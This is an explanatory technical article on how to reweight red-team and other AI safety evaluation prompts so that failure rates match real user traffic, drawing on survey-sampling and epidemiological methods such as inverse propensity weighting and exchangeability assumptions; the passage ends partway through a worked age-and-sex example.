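# Reweighting AI evaluation prompts to match real traffic, and what fails when red-teamers choose them

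## What does a failure rate on an evaluation set say about real use?

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff usually run it on a set of prompts, grade the replies and publish the share that went wrong. People write some of the prompts, other models generate some, and others are real user messages that staff kept because an earlier model handled them badly. OpenAI reports such results in "system cards", the safety documents that accompany its models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on one set of hard prompts "are not representative of average production traffic", where "production traffic" means the messages that users ordinarily send.

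A reader who sees a 10% failure rate in such a document cannot tell whether users will meet the failure in one conversation in ten or one in a hundred thousand. Survey statisticians and epidemiologists have long worked on a similar problem. People who volunteer for a study are seldom representative of the public, so researchers give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented among the volunteers. In theory, evaluators can reweight prompts in the same way.

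### Finding failures and counting them

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes two goals that pre-release tests usually serve together. Testers want to see how the model behaves under stress, in situations that are very unlikely to arise in use. They also want to know what kinds of misbehaviour the model is prone to and how often each will occur after release.

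If a tester can get a model to write usable instructions for a nerve agent more than once, the model is capable of it, however contrived the prompt and however many earlier attempts failed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a reproduced failure settles whether a model has a capability, while a test that finds no failures is almost no evidence on that question, however long the test is. Deliberate search is also the only practical way to find very rare failures. A sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concedes about its own sampling approach.

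A failure rate depends on the mix of prompts it is averaged over. Suppose a model fails on 40% of prompts that disguise a dangerous request as fiction and on 0.1% of everything else. If half the prompts in a test are disguised requests, the model fails on about 20% of the test. If one user message in ten thousand is a disguised request, it fails on about 0.104% of messages in real use. Both rates are correct for the same model, but only the second is averaged over the mix of prompts users send.

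Five terms make the problem exact.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | All the prompts, with their conversation history, that users send to a deployed model in a stated period | Everything pupils typed into a homework chatbot in March |
| Evaluation set | The prompts on which testers ran and graded the model, not a random draw from traffic | 500 awkward questions in the safety team's spreadsheet |
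| Reference sample | A probability sample of traffic: every prompt had a known, nonzero chance of selection | 2,000 March messages that a computer picked by lottery |
| Outcome ($y$) | The grade for one prompt: 1 if the model failed, 0 if it did not | $y=1$, because the chatbot made up a quotation |
| Features ($x$) | Whatever someone has recorded about a prompt in both the evaluation set and the reference sample | History, Spanish, 40 words, third message in the chat |

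The second job of an evaluation is to learn the average outcome over all $N$ prompts in traffic,

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{traffic}} y_i ,$$

while the test yields the average over the $n$ prompts in the evaluation set,

$$\bar{y}_E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in E} y_i .$$

The two agree only if the evaluation set happens to contain failures in the same proportion as traffic does.

Even someone with access to the logs has to decide which traffic to count. Williams and colleagues sampled about 1.3 million user messages uniformly at random from ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also excluded temporary chats, employees' chats, enterprise customers, outside software that calls the model directly, the coding product Codex and any conversation with a file attached. They therefore describe their rates as most representative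 of the traffic that remained.

### A score needs a stated population

Several papers from 2026 make this demand of benchmarks in general. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, holds that evidence can support a particular inference from a benchmark result to specified unobserved cases under specified conditions, but that no benchmark is valid or invalid by itself. The same score may be good evidence about further questions from the same template and poor evidence about open-ended professional work. Reynolds cites Binette and Reiter (2024) on how benchmark conclusions become confused when researchers don't state the population or how they gathered the data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, use the older name for the requirement, external validity, which requires the evidence to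 extend to the people, circumstances, period and workflow in which an institution will rely on the system.

Kaur's version is the most telling, because Kaur is defending benchmarks against people who think them nearly worthless. Kaur calculates that a model with a true harm rate of 1% would get through 299 independent prompts without a harmful reply less than 5% of the time, since $0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$. AdvBench, a public safety benchmark, has 520 prompts, which is enough to rule out a rate that high if the model gives no harmful replies. But Kaur notes that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because it changes with the method of eliciting harm, the scoring rule and the way testers sample prompts, even when the model stays fixed. A result of no harmful replies on AdvBench therefore bounds the failure rate only on prompts like AdvBench's. Applying that bound to real traffic also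 requires what Kaur calls distributional validity, a match between test inputs and deployment inputs, which Kaur lists as a separate requirement from sample size.

Developers have partly taken the point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has one section for "challenging" prompts and another for "representative" ones.

### Three sources of prompts

For estimating a failure rate, how a prompt got into the evaluation set matters more than whether it is "real" or "artificial", the contrast that writers on evaluation often draw. At least three sources of prompts differ in this way and should be kept separate.

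Some prompts come from chats that ordinary users agreed to share. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its makers offered free access to ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to users who explicitly consented to the release of their transcripts with identifying details removed. These users chatted for their own purposes, and nobody selected conversations because they were likely to make a model fail. The collection is still unrepresentative. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suspected that voluntarily shared chats would underrepresent sensitive uses, and that people's habits had changed considerably in two or three years. About 67% of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

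Other prompts come from volunteers who write them for a test. In PRISM, a research dataset, participants talked with language models and graded every reply for satisfaction. In public red-teaming, which *Reality Check* (2025) describes as a complement to expert red-teaming, members of the public try out a system under controlled or "challenge" conditions. Those who try to make it fail are also red-teamers, so this source overlaps with the next. These volunteers know they are taking part in a test, and what they write depends on how the organisers describe the task. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports simulations with 45 sets of instructions, in which changing the instructions changed both the attacks and the harms found. The attackers were language models, so the result may not carry over to people to the same degree. If it does, a public red-teaming challenge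 does not sample a fixed population of prompts, because different instructions would have produced a different mix.

Red-team prompts proper are in the set because they cause failures. A red-teamer may write them or select them from existing prompts. According to Williams and colleagues, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are production prompts that had previously induced misbehaviour. Ordinary users wrote them, so they look natural, but they belong with the red-team material because of how staff selected them. For the jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra card, attacker models generated the prompts under instructions to get past the safeguards of GPT models. OpenAI remarks that two older models refused less often on these prompts, as one would expect, since the attackers had designed them to defeat earlier models. In both cases, a prompt was included at least partly because some model had failed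 on it ($y = 1$) or seemed likely to. Prompts in WildChat and PRISM were not selected this way.

### Why a bigger set does not help

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. An analyst could sample one English message in a thousand and one Welsh message in ten, then correct for the imbalance exactly because she set both rates. Online platforms already use probability samples to monitor content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system in which a language model labels a probability sample of a platform's content, and the operators check the model's error rates on subsamples drawn using the same sampling design.

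Any other selection process gives a nonprobability sample, even when it draws from real traffic. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* that conversations often reach a human grader because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's interest.

It is tempting to think that enough prompts will wash the problem out. Take a model that fails on 10% of traffic, and a collection process that picks up failures at twice the rate of successes. The expected share of failures in the collection is

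$$\frac{2 \times 0.10}{2 \times 0.10 + 1 \times 0.90} \approx 18.2\% ,$$

and the number of prompts does not appear in the formula. With 50 prompts and a result right at that expected value, the usual 95% interval runs from about 7.5% to 28.9% and includes the truth by virtue of being vague. With 5,000 it runs from about 17.1% to 19.3% and excludes it. More data shrinks the random error and leaves the selection error where it was, at least as long as the set remains a small part of traffic and the process that fills it stays the same.

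Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of selective sampling on PRISM, where they had every participant's grade and so knew the right answer. They drew samples in which replies that a participant had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as other replies, then analysed each sample as if it were random. With a budget of 5% of the data, the correlation between selection and outcome was only 0.029, yet the resulting bias was about as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey panel. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. They quote the statistician Xiao-Li Meng on this "Big Data Paradox": "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Red-teamers presumably favour failures far more strongly than two to one, so the distortion in a red-team set should be larger.

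### Volunteers in health research

Medical researchers often use nonprobability samples because probability samples are expensive, above all when a study needs blood or tissue. Wang, Graubard and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient and Robust Propensity-Score-Based Methods for Population Inference using Epidemiologic Cohorts*, give the example of UK Biobank, a large British health study whose volunteers had half the mortality rate of the UK population. The cohort's raw death rate is therefore not a sound estimate of the national rate. Researchers can, however, compare the volunteers with a probability survey of the same population, find which kinds of people are underrepresented, and give those people more weight. *RAILS* (2025) applies this approach to All of Us, an American volunteer cohort.

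In AI testing, the evaluation set corresponds to the cohort, the reference sample to the survey, and traffic to the national population. A model's failure on a prompt corresponds to a participant's death or illness. The bias usually runs in the opposite direction, because UK Biobank participants are healthier than the population while red-team prompts cause failures more often than real traffic does, but the weighting method is the same in both cases.

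The analogy is inexact in an important way, because a red-teamer may write a prompt that never occurs in real traffic. Wang and colleagues define the cohort as a subset of the population, so everyone in the cohort belonged to the population before being invited to enrol. Each person in the population has a participation rate, which is their chance of joining. A prompt that never occurs in traffic is outside the population, so strictly it has no participation rate.

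Weighting kinds of prompt instead of single prompts fixes this problem, where a kind is all prompts with the same features $x$. The weight for a kind is its frequency in traffic divided by its frequency in the evaluation set, and that ratio makes sense even if the two collections share no prompts. But a red-teamer's contrived medical question now represents every real medical question with the same recorded features, so the calculation depends on the model failing equally often on both.

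No published study appears to have used cohort-and-survey weighting on red-team prompts, but closely related methods exist. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) weights scores from one set of coding prompts to estimate scores on another. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, correct human ratings of AI outputs when the raters and outputs in a study differ from those in deployment, and test the correction on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

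The closest study is *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024), which weighted in the reverse direction, from typical queries towards red-team ones. It used toxicity scores for 40,000 examples standing in for typical user queries, and 38,961 unscored queries from a red-teaming dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. The aim was to put an upper limit on the median toxicity of a chatbot's replies to the red-team queries. Without weighting, the limit was 0.00078, which failed because the observed median was slightly higher, at 0.00083. With weighting, the limit was 0.01541, which held but was almost nineteen times the observed median.

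## How does inverse propensity weighting map an evaluation set onto traffic?

Inverse propensity weighting works out how many traffic messages each test prompt should represent, then averages the grades using those numbers as weights. The version below draws on cohort work by Wang, Graubard and colleagues and on *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (Wang, Valliant and Li, 2020), which gives steps for doing nearly the same calculation in standard survey software.

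### A chatbot with four kinds of prompt

Suppose users send a chatbot 10 million messages in a month. Of these, 2% concern a sensitive subject such as weapons, and the other 98% are ordinary. Some users phrase their messages adversarially, using wording meant to get past the model's refusals. This happens in 5% of the sensitive messages and 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The developer tests the model on 1,000 prompts, most of them from red-teamers.

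| Kind of prompt | Messages in traffic | Failure rate | Expected failures in traffic | Prompts in evaluation set | Expected failures in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive, adversarial | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 640 | 128 |
| Sensitive, plain | 190,000 | 0.5% | 950 | 160 | 0.8 |
| Ordinary, adversarial | 9,800 | 2% | 196 | 100 | 2 |
| Ordinary, plain | 9,790,200 | 0.01% | 979 | 100 | 0.01 |
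| All | 10,000,000 | 0.041% | 4,125 | 1,000 | 130.81 |

The true failure rate is about 41 per 100,000 messages. The expected raw rate in the test is 13.1%, more than 300 times as high. Sensitive adversarial messages make up one message in a thousand but cause nearly half of all failures. Ordinary plain messages are so common that they cause nearly a quarter, even though the model almost never fails on them.

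### From two collections to one rate

The method has six steps.

1. Record the same features $x$ for every prompt in the evaluation set $E$ and in the reference sample $R$. Here the features are topic and phrasing.
2. Pool the two collections. Each evaluation prompt counts once. Each reference prompt carries its survey weight $d_i$, which is one divided by its chance of selection, so a message that came out of a one-in-100 lottery carries a weight of 100.
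3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts, from the features alone, whether a prompt in the pool came from the evaluation set. The fitted probability $\hat p(x)$ is the propensity score.
4. Turn that probability into odds, which estimate the participation rate: $\hat\pi(x) = \hat p(x)/(1-\hat p(x))$.
5. Invert the participation rate to get the prompt's weight, $w_i = 1/\hat\pi(x_i)$.
6. Take the weighted mean of the grades:

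$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum_{i\in E} w_i\, y_i}{\sum_{i\in E} w_i}.$$

The method uses grades only in the last step, and only for the evaluation set, so nobody has to grade the reference sample. The reference sample is still necessary because, as Wu (2022) points out in *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples*, correcting the bias of a nonprobability sample requires outside information about the population.

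One labeller, human or machine, should label both the evaluation prompts and the traffic without knowing which collection each prompt came from. Otherwise, a difference in labelling can look like a difference between the collections. Wang, Graubard and colleagues tested their methods on two large American health surveys that covered roughly the same population. Once properly weighted, the surveys agreed closely on most characteristics but not on health status, which people rated for themselves in one survey and a household member rated for them in the other. Prompts would have the same problem if red-teamers tagged their own attacks as adversarial while an automatic classifier tagged the traffic.

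For the third step, the model is $\log\{p(x)/(1-p(x))\} = \beta^{\mathsf T}x$, and the analyst chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that maximise

$$\tilde\ell(\beta) = \sum_{i\in E}\log p(x_i) + \sum_{i\in R} d_i \log\{1-p(x_i)\}.$$

The first sum is larger when the model gives evaluation prompts high probabilities, and the second is larger when it gives traffic messages low probabilities. Statisticians call this a pseudo-likelihood because the second sum uses the weighted reference sample to estimate a sum over all 10 million messages.

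In the example, let the reference sample be 100,000 messages, each with a weight of 100. About 100 of them will be sensitive and adversarial, and these stand for 10,000 messages. If the regression includes topic, phrasing and the product of the two, it can give each of the four kinds its own probability. The best value for the first kind is then $640/(640+10{,}000) \approx 0.060$. The odds are $640/10{,}000 = 0.064$, and the weight is 15.625, so each of these 640 prompts stands for about 16 messages. The weights for the other three kinds, in the order of the table, are 1,187.5, 98 and 97,902. Multiplying the expected failures by these weights gives

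$$128(15.625) + 0.8(1{,}187.5) + 2(98) + 0.01(97{,}902) \approx 4{,}125,$$

and dividing by the total weight of 10 million recovers the true rate of 41 per 100,000.

This works only if the regression has the right form. Suppose the analyst includes topic and phrasing but leaves out their product, the interaction term. This amounts to assuming that adversarial phrasing multiplies a prompt's odds of being in the evaluation set by the same factor for sensitive and ordinary requests. In these data the factors are 76 and 999, and the weighted estimate comes out at about 80 per 100,000, nearly double the truth, even though both features are recorded. Wang, Valliant and Li give missing interaction terms as their example of the errors this kind of weighting is sensitive to. It is obvious which product to add when there are only four kinds of prompt, but with thirty features and a few thousand prompts,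 the analyst has to guess which products matter.

### Why the odds give the participation rate

It may seem odd to estimate one probability and then use a function of it. The reason lies in how the pool counts messages. For the moment, assume that testers took their evaluation prompts from real traffic. Every message is then in the pool once as traffic. If testers also chose it for the evaluation set, it is there a second time. A message with participation rate $\pi$ therefore contributes one traffic entry for certain and, on average, $\pi$ evaluation entries. Among entries with these features, the share that belongs to the evaluation set is

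$$p = \frac{\pi}{1+\pi}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Using $p$ directly would understate the participation rate, though not by much when the rate is small. In the example the error is largest for the first kind of prompt, at 0.060 against 0.064. Wang, Valliant and Li note that an analyst could skip the conversion if every participation rate were extremely small. (Their numbered recipe prints the odds themselves as the final weight. That is a slip, and their formula for the estimator correctly uses the inverse.)

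When the survey weights are large and very uneven, a few heavily weighted reference prompts dominate the regression, and its coefficients vary a great deal from one reference sample to the next. Wang, Graubard and colleagues propose multiplying all the survey weights by one constant, so that they add up to the number of units in the reference sample. In the example the constant is 1/100. This changes only the regression's intercept. Every estimated participation rate comes out 100 times too high, but the error cancels when step 6 divides by the total weight.

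Rescaling can make the estimate much more precise. In one of their simulations, it changed the range of the survey weights from 23–618 to 0.2–5.1 and reduced the variance of the weighted mean by about 60%. The four-kind example would gain nothing, because its regression reproduces the cell counts exactly and rescaling leaves the relative weights unchanged. Rescaling helps when the model has to smooth over many features, or over continuous ones such as prompt length.

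### Ignorable selection and overlap

Let $\delta_i = 1$ if message $i$ enters the evaluation set and 0 if it does not. The method needs two conditions, which Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, adapted from the study of missing data. The first is ignorable selection:

$$P(\delta_i = 1 \mid x_i, y_i) = P(\delta_i = 1 \mid x_i) = \pi(x_i).$$

Among messages with the same features, those on which the model fails must be no likelier to enter the test than those on which it succeeds. The second condition is overlap:

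$$\pi(x_i) > 0 \quad\text{for every message } i \text{ in traffic}.$$

A short calculation shows what each condition does. Averaged over the ways in which the evaluation set might have turned out, the weighted total of failures is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i\in E}\frac{y_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right] = \sum_{i\in\text{traffic}} \frac{P(\delta_i=1\mid x_i,y_i)}{\pi(x_i)}\,y_i = \sum_{i\in\text{traffic}} y_i .$$

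The last equality holds because ignorable selection makes the numerator equal to the denominator. Without overlap, the fraction would be zero over zero for some messages, and the total would omit their failures.

"Ignorable" is a misleading word, as Chen and colleagues remark, because an analyst cannot ignore the selection. The condition requires selection to be unrelated to the outcome after adjusting for the features, and it can fail badly. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”*, a response to Wu's review, describes an attempt to estimate how many Americans do voluntary work. The official survey put the figure at 24.8%. Two estimates from a nonprobability sample, one of them by inverse propensity weighting, were close to 50%, with standard errors below one percentage point. The analysts had adjusted for demographics, home ownership and medical insurance.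 Presumably people who join such a sample are also more likely to volunteer for other things, and those features did not capture this tendency.

Selection can be ignorable for one outcome and not for another, even in the same dataset. Wang, Valliant and Li treated one US health survey as if it were a volunteer cohort, weighted it towards a second survey and compared 15-year death rates. The unweighted cancer death rate was about 25% too high, and weighting brought it to within about 3% of the benchmark. For heart disease, the unweighted death rate was 134% too high, and the weighted estimates were still 43% to 58% too high. They suspect their model lacked important predictors of heart disease. Similarly, weights that give a good estimate of how often an AI model invents quotations could give a poor estimate of how often it produces dangerous instructions.

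Overlap is usually easier to satisfy than ignorable selection when the categories are broad. Beresovsky, Gershunskaya and Savitsky (2023), in *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples*, observe that it becomes less tenable as the classification gets finer. Most evaluation sets contain some medical questions, but far fewer contain a medical question in Welsh, forty messages into a conversation. Recording more about each prompt therefore makes ignorable selection more believable and overlap less so.

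Chen and colleagues also assume that, given the features, one unit's entry into the sample does not affect another's. Wu calls this assumption questionable when people enter in clusters. A red-teamer creates a cluster by finding one attack that works and submitting twenty variants of it. The weighted average may still be valid, but the usual standard error will be too small, because twenty variants provide much less information than twenty separately discovered attacks.

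### Prompts that no user sent

A prompt that a red-teamer made up has no participation rate, so its weight has to come from how common its kind is in each collection. Let $f_T(x)$ be the share of traffic with features $x$, and $f_E(x)$ the corresponding share in the process that produced the evaluation set. The weight is their ratio, which statisticians call a density ratio:

$$r(x) = \frac{f_T(x)}{f_E(x)}.$$

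If $m(x)$ is the average failure rate for prompts of kind $x$, then

$$\sum_x f_E(x)\, r(x)\, m(x) = \sum_x f_T(x)\, m(x) = \mu .$$

For sensitive adversarial prompts the ratio is $0.001/0.64 \approx 0.0016$, and for ordinary plain ones it is $0.979/0.1 \approx 9.8$. These are the earlier weights, 15.625 and 97,902, divided by 10,000.

The match follows from Bayes' rule. The odds that a pooled prompt with features $x$ came from the evaluation set are $n f_E(x)/\{N f_T(x)\}$, where $n$ and $N$ are the sizes of the evaluation set and of traffic. The inverse of these odds is $r(x)$ times $N/n$, a constant that cancels in the weighted mean. An analyst can therefore run the same regression and the same six steps whether testers drew their prompts from traffic or invented them, as long as she doesn't interpret the odds as a chance of selection.

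The conditions change to suit. Overlap becomes the requirement that $f_E(x) > 0$ wherever $f_T(x) > 0$. It runs in one direction only: the evaluation set may include kinds of prompt that users never send, and these simply get a weight of zero. In place of ignorable selection, the model must fail equally often, on average, on evaluation prompts and traffic prompts with the same features:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x, \text{evaluation set}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid x, \text{traffic}\,].$$

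(Weak exchangeability has the same form, with scores in place of features.) This condition is harder to meet when testers write their own prompts. Adversarial requests drawn from traffic were at least sent by somebody, but those that testers write may be more skilful than anything users produce, and labelling both "adversarial" will hide the difference.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, define a "deployment-weighted" score that multiplies each benchmark item's result by the density ratio between deployment and benchmark. To reduce the variance, they add a correction based on easily obtained signals, such as another model's grades. Their theorem assumes that the ratio is known and bounded, and their experiments on eight public benchmarks do not test the deployment-weighted score. *Importance Sampling is All You Need*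 estimates the ratio by training a separate neural network to model the prompts in each collection and comparing the probabilities that the two networks assign. This is harder than using logistic regression, which only has to tell the two collections apart.

### Rival estimators

The six steps are essentially what Wang, Valliant and Li call the adjusted logistic method. Chen and colleagues had earlier proposed modelling the participation rate directly. They assume that $\pi(x)$ itself follows a logistic curve and maximise

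$$\sum_{i\in E}\log\frac{\pi(x_i)}{1-\pi(x_i)} + \sum_{i\in R} d_i\log\{1-\pi(x_i)\}.$$

This keeps every estimated rate below 1, which the two-stage method using the odds does not guarantee. But it needs special programming, and Wang, Valliant and Li report that rescaling the survey weights biases it.

The choice between the Chen method and the adjusted logistic method hardly matters for prompts, because an evaluation set is a tiny fraction of any popular model's traffic. In simulations by Wang, Valliant and Li, each method was approximately unbiased when the curve it assumes was the true one. When the other curve was true, the bias at the lowest participation rate was 0.05% for the Chen method and 0.19% for the adjusted logistic method. When a fifth of the population took part, the biases were 7.8% and 2.85%. The two methods give identical answers in the four-kind example. If red-teamers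 wrote the prompts, only the adjusted logistic method has a natural interpretation, because its model for the odds is also a model for the density ratio.

An older shortcut leaves the survey weights out of the regression. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Big Data* (2021) describes Elliott and Valliant's version, in which analysts fit any classifier to the unweighted pool, then multiply its odds by each prompt's chance of selection into the reference sample. This suits text because a modern classifier can pick up patterns that a short list of features would miss. Elliott and Valliant assumed that the two samples share no members, but Beresovsky and colleagues prove that the formula holds however many they share, as long as selection into one is independent of selection into the other. The multiplication matters whenever some kinds of message were more likely than others to enter the reference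 sample, and analysts who leave it out are relying on strong exchangeability.

Doubly robust estimators add a second model, $\hat m(x)$, which predicts the failure rate from the features. The analyst applies it to the reference sample and then uses the weighted evaluation set to correct its errors:

$$\hat\mu_{DR} = \frac{\sum_{i\in R} d_i\,\hat m(x_i)}{\sum_{i\in R} d_i} + \frac{\sum_{i\in E} w_i\{y_i-\hat m(x_i)\}}{\sum_{i\in E} w_i}.$$

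The corrections average to zero if the failure model is right, so bad weights do no harm. If the weights are right, the corrections remove the failure model's error. Chen and colleagues checked this on simulated populations of 20,000, leaving a relevant variable out of one model or the other. Plain weighting failed when the participation model was wrong and plain prediction failed when the outcome model was wrong, but the doubly robust estimate did well in both cases.

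The name "doubly robust" overstates the method's protection, though. Chen and colleagues did not simulate the case in which both statistical models are wrong, and both models assume ignorable selection. If some unrecorded property of a prompt affects both whether it is selected and whether the AI fails on it, both models are wrong. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) also warns that doubly robust estimates of a proportion can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and can be inefficient when the proportion is very small, as it is for rare failures. It proposes using a weighted average of the observed grades, which stays in range, but this estimate is still zero if the test found no failures.

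### How much a thousand prompts are worth

Weighting recovers the right rate in the example only on average over many hypothetical tests. How far a single test can stray depends on how unequal the weights are. The usual summary is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{n}{1+\mathrm{CV}^2},$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. With equal weights $n_{\text{eff}}$ is simply $n$. Here the CV is about 2.9 and the effective sample size is about 104. The 100 ordinary plain prompts carry 98% of the total weight, so the other 900 add almost nothing to it.

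A high effective sample size is not evidence that the weights are right. *Comments on “Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples”* gives the example of an online panel that a survey firm has already matched to the population on every recorded feature. The weights will hardly vary, so the effective sample size will be high, but the selection bias may be just as large as before.

The formula is also only a rule of thumb, because it assumes that grades vary equally in every cell. In the example, the heavily weighted prompts almost never fail, so their grades vary very little. The variance formula of Zhang and colleagues, without the easily obtained signals, gives a standard error of about 98.5 per 100,000, the same as a random sample of roughly 425 traffic messages would give. That is better than 104 messages but still far too few to estimate a rate of 41 per 100,000, since 425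 random messages would contain fewer than 0.2 failures on average.

The problem comes from one cell, the 100 ordinary plain prompts, which represent 98% of traffic but produce only 0.01 failures on average. In 99 tests out of 100, none of them fail, and the weighted estimate averages about 31 per 100,000 because it misses the nearly one-quarter of failures that occur in ordinary use. In the remaining test, one of these prompts fails, and because that failure represents 97,902 messages, the estimate jumps to about 1,000 per 100,000.

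The analyst sees only one of these tests, almost certainly one in which no ordinary plain prompt fails. The standard error she computes from its grades will be about 12 per 100,000, because a cell with no failures has an estimated variance of zero. Yet 100 successes in 100 trials are compatible, at the 95% level, with a failure rate of up to 3% in that cell, which alone would mean about 2,900 failures per 100,000 messages. Adding 10,000 ordinary plain prompts would reduce the true standard error to about 15 per 100,000, while adding another 10,000 sensitive adversarial prompts would leave it unchanged.

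## What do strong and weak exchangeability require?

In step 3 of the weighting method, each reference prompt enters the regression with its survey weight. Epidemiologists who use matching methods, a related family of techniques, often left those weights out because the scores were steadier without them. Wang, Graubard and colleagues found that this shortcut depends on an extra assumption, which they named strong exchangeability. When that assumption fails, the estimate is biased even if the regression model is correct. The assumption "has previously been unknown", according to *Improving External Validity of Epidemiologic Analyses by Incorporating Data from Population-Based Surveys*, a University of Maryland dissertation on the same methods. Wang and colleagues replaced strong exchangeability with a milder condition, weak exchangeability.

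### Balancing scores

Both assumptions are about comparisons between people, or prompts, with the same score. A score combines all the recorded features into one number, which helps because very few prompts match on all of topic, language, length and position in the conversation. The statisticians Rosenbaum and Rubin developed the idea in 1983 for comparing treated and untreated patients, and called a suitable number a balancing score.

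According to Li (2024), in *Exchangeability assumption in propensity-score based adjustment methods for population mean estimation*, a score used to describe a population must be at least as fine as the participation rate, meaning that it never gives the same value to people whose chances of joining differ. Suitable scores range from the full list of features $x$, which is the finest, to the participation rate $\pi(x)$, which is the coarsest. Any score that puts people in the same order as $\pi(x)$, such as its logarithm, is equally coarse.

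The rule follows from ignorable selection. If everyone with score $b$ has the same participation rate, whether one of them joins is unrelated to the outcome, so those who join have the same average outcome as the whole group. But if the score is too coarse, a group might mix people who join 1% of the time with people who join 4% of the time. People who join more often will then be overrepresented among the volunteers, and if they are also sicker, the volunteers will be sicker than the group they are supposed to represent.

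Weak exchangeability is the equality that a fine enough score delivers:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid b(x), \text{cohort}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid b(x), \text{population}\,].$$

For prompts, it requires the model to fail equally often on evaluation prompts and traffic prompts with the same score. It is slightly less demanding than ignorable selection because it concerns only averages.

Strong exchangeability brings in a third group:

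$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \mid b(x), \text{cohort}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid b(x), \text{unweighted survey}\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \mid b(x), \text{population}\,].$$

A survey that deliberately recruits extra old people resembles the population only after the analyst applies the survey's weights. Strong exchangeability requires the unweighted sample, even with its extra old people, to have the same average outcome as the population at every score.

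### Why matching methods need the strong assumption

Inverse propensity weighting converts the score into a participation rate and weights by its inverse. Matching methods use the score only to judge how similar people are. In subclassification, an older matching method, the analyst sorts everyone by score, divides the list into classes and splits the total survey weight in each class equally among its cohort members. Each cohort member in a class then represents the same number of people, however wide the range of scores in that class.

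Kernel weighting drops the classes. *A Kernel Weighting Approach to Improve Population Representativeness* (Li, 2019) describes the original version in four steps.

1. Pool the cohort and the survey, count each person once, and fit a logistic regression that predicts who came from the cohort. This gives everyone a score $\hat p$.
2. For each survey participant $i$, compute the gap $\hat p_i - \hat p_j$ to every cohort member $j$.
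3. Divide participant $i$'s survey weight among the cohort members, with the largest shares going to the smallest gaps. Member $j$'s share is

$$k_{ij} = \frac{K\{(\hat p_i - \hat p_j)/h\}}{\sum_{l} K\{(\hat p_i - \hat p_l)/h\}},$$

where $K$ is a function such as the bell curve and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the shares shrink as the gap widens.

4. Add up what each cohort member has received: $w_j = \sum_i k_{ij} d_i$.

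If a survey participant represents 5,000 people, matching divides that weight of 5,000 among the cohort members, mostly those with nearly the same score. The cohort's weights therefore add up to the survey's estimate of the population size. Matching avoids the extreme weights that inverse weighting produces when an estimated participation rate is close to zero, and Li (2024) considers it less sensitive to errors in the regression.

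Very uneven survey weights make regression coefficients unstable, which was a sensible reason to leave the weights out of the regression in step 1. Omitting them there may also have looked harmless because they are still used in step 4.

It changes what the score measures, however. If $\pi_S(x)$ is the chance that a person with features $x$ enters the survey, then the odds from the unweighted regression estimate

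$$\frac{p_0(x)}{1-p_0(x)} = \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_S(x)}.$$

Two people can have the same ratio but very different participation rates, because the survey's designers sampled one of them more heavily. By Li's rule, the score is then too coarse. Matching on it makes the cohort comparable with the raw survey, but extending the comparison to the population requires the strong assumption. The theorem in Li's 2019 presentation required the cohort and the survey to have equal average outcomes at each score, but had no separate condition connecting either of them to the population.

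### A correct model and a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with age and sex. The numbers in this version are invented. Old people are four times as likely as young people to join the cohort, and women are twice as likely as men. The survey's designers also sample old people at four times the rate of young people, but they sample women and men at the same rate.

| Group | Population | Survey | Cohort | Disease rate |
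|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| Old men | 1,000,000 | 400 | 400 | 10% |
| Young women | 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 4% |
| Old women | 1,000,000 | 400 | 800 | 12% |
| All | 4,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 7% |

The raw cohort has a disease rate of 9.7%. An analyst now fits the unweighted regression with both age and sex in it. At either age, the cohort has as many men as the survey and twice as many women, so every man gets a score of 1/2 and every woman gets a score of 2/3. The coefficient for age is zero, which is correct because age does not help to tell this cohort from this survey.

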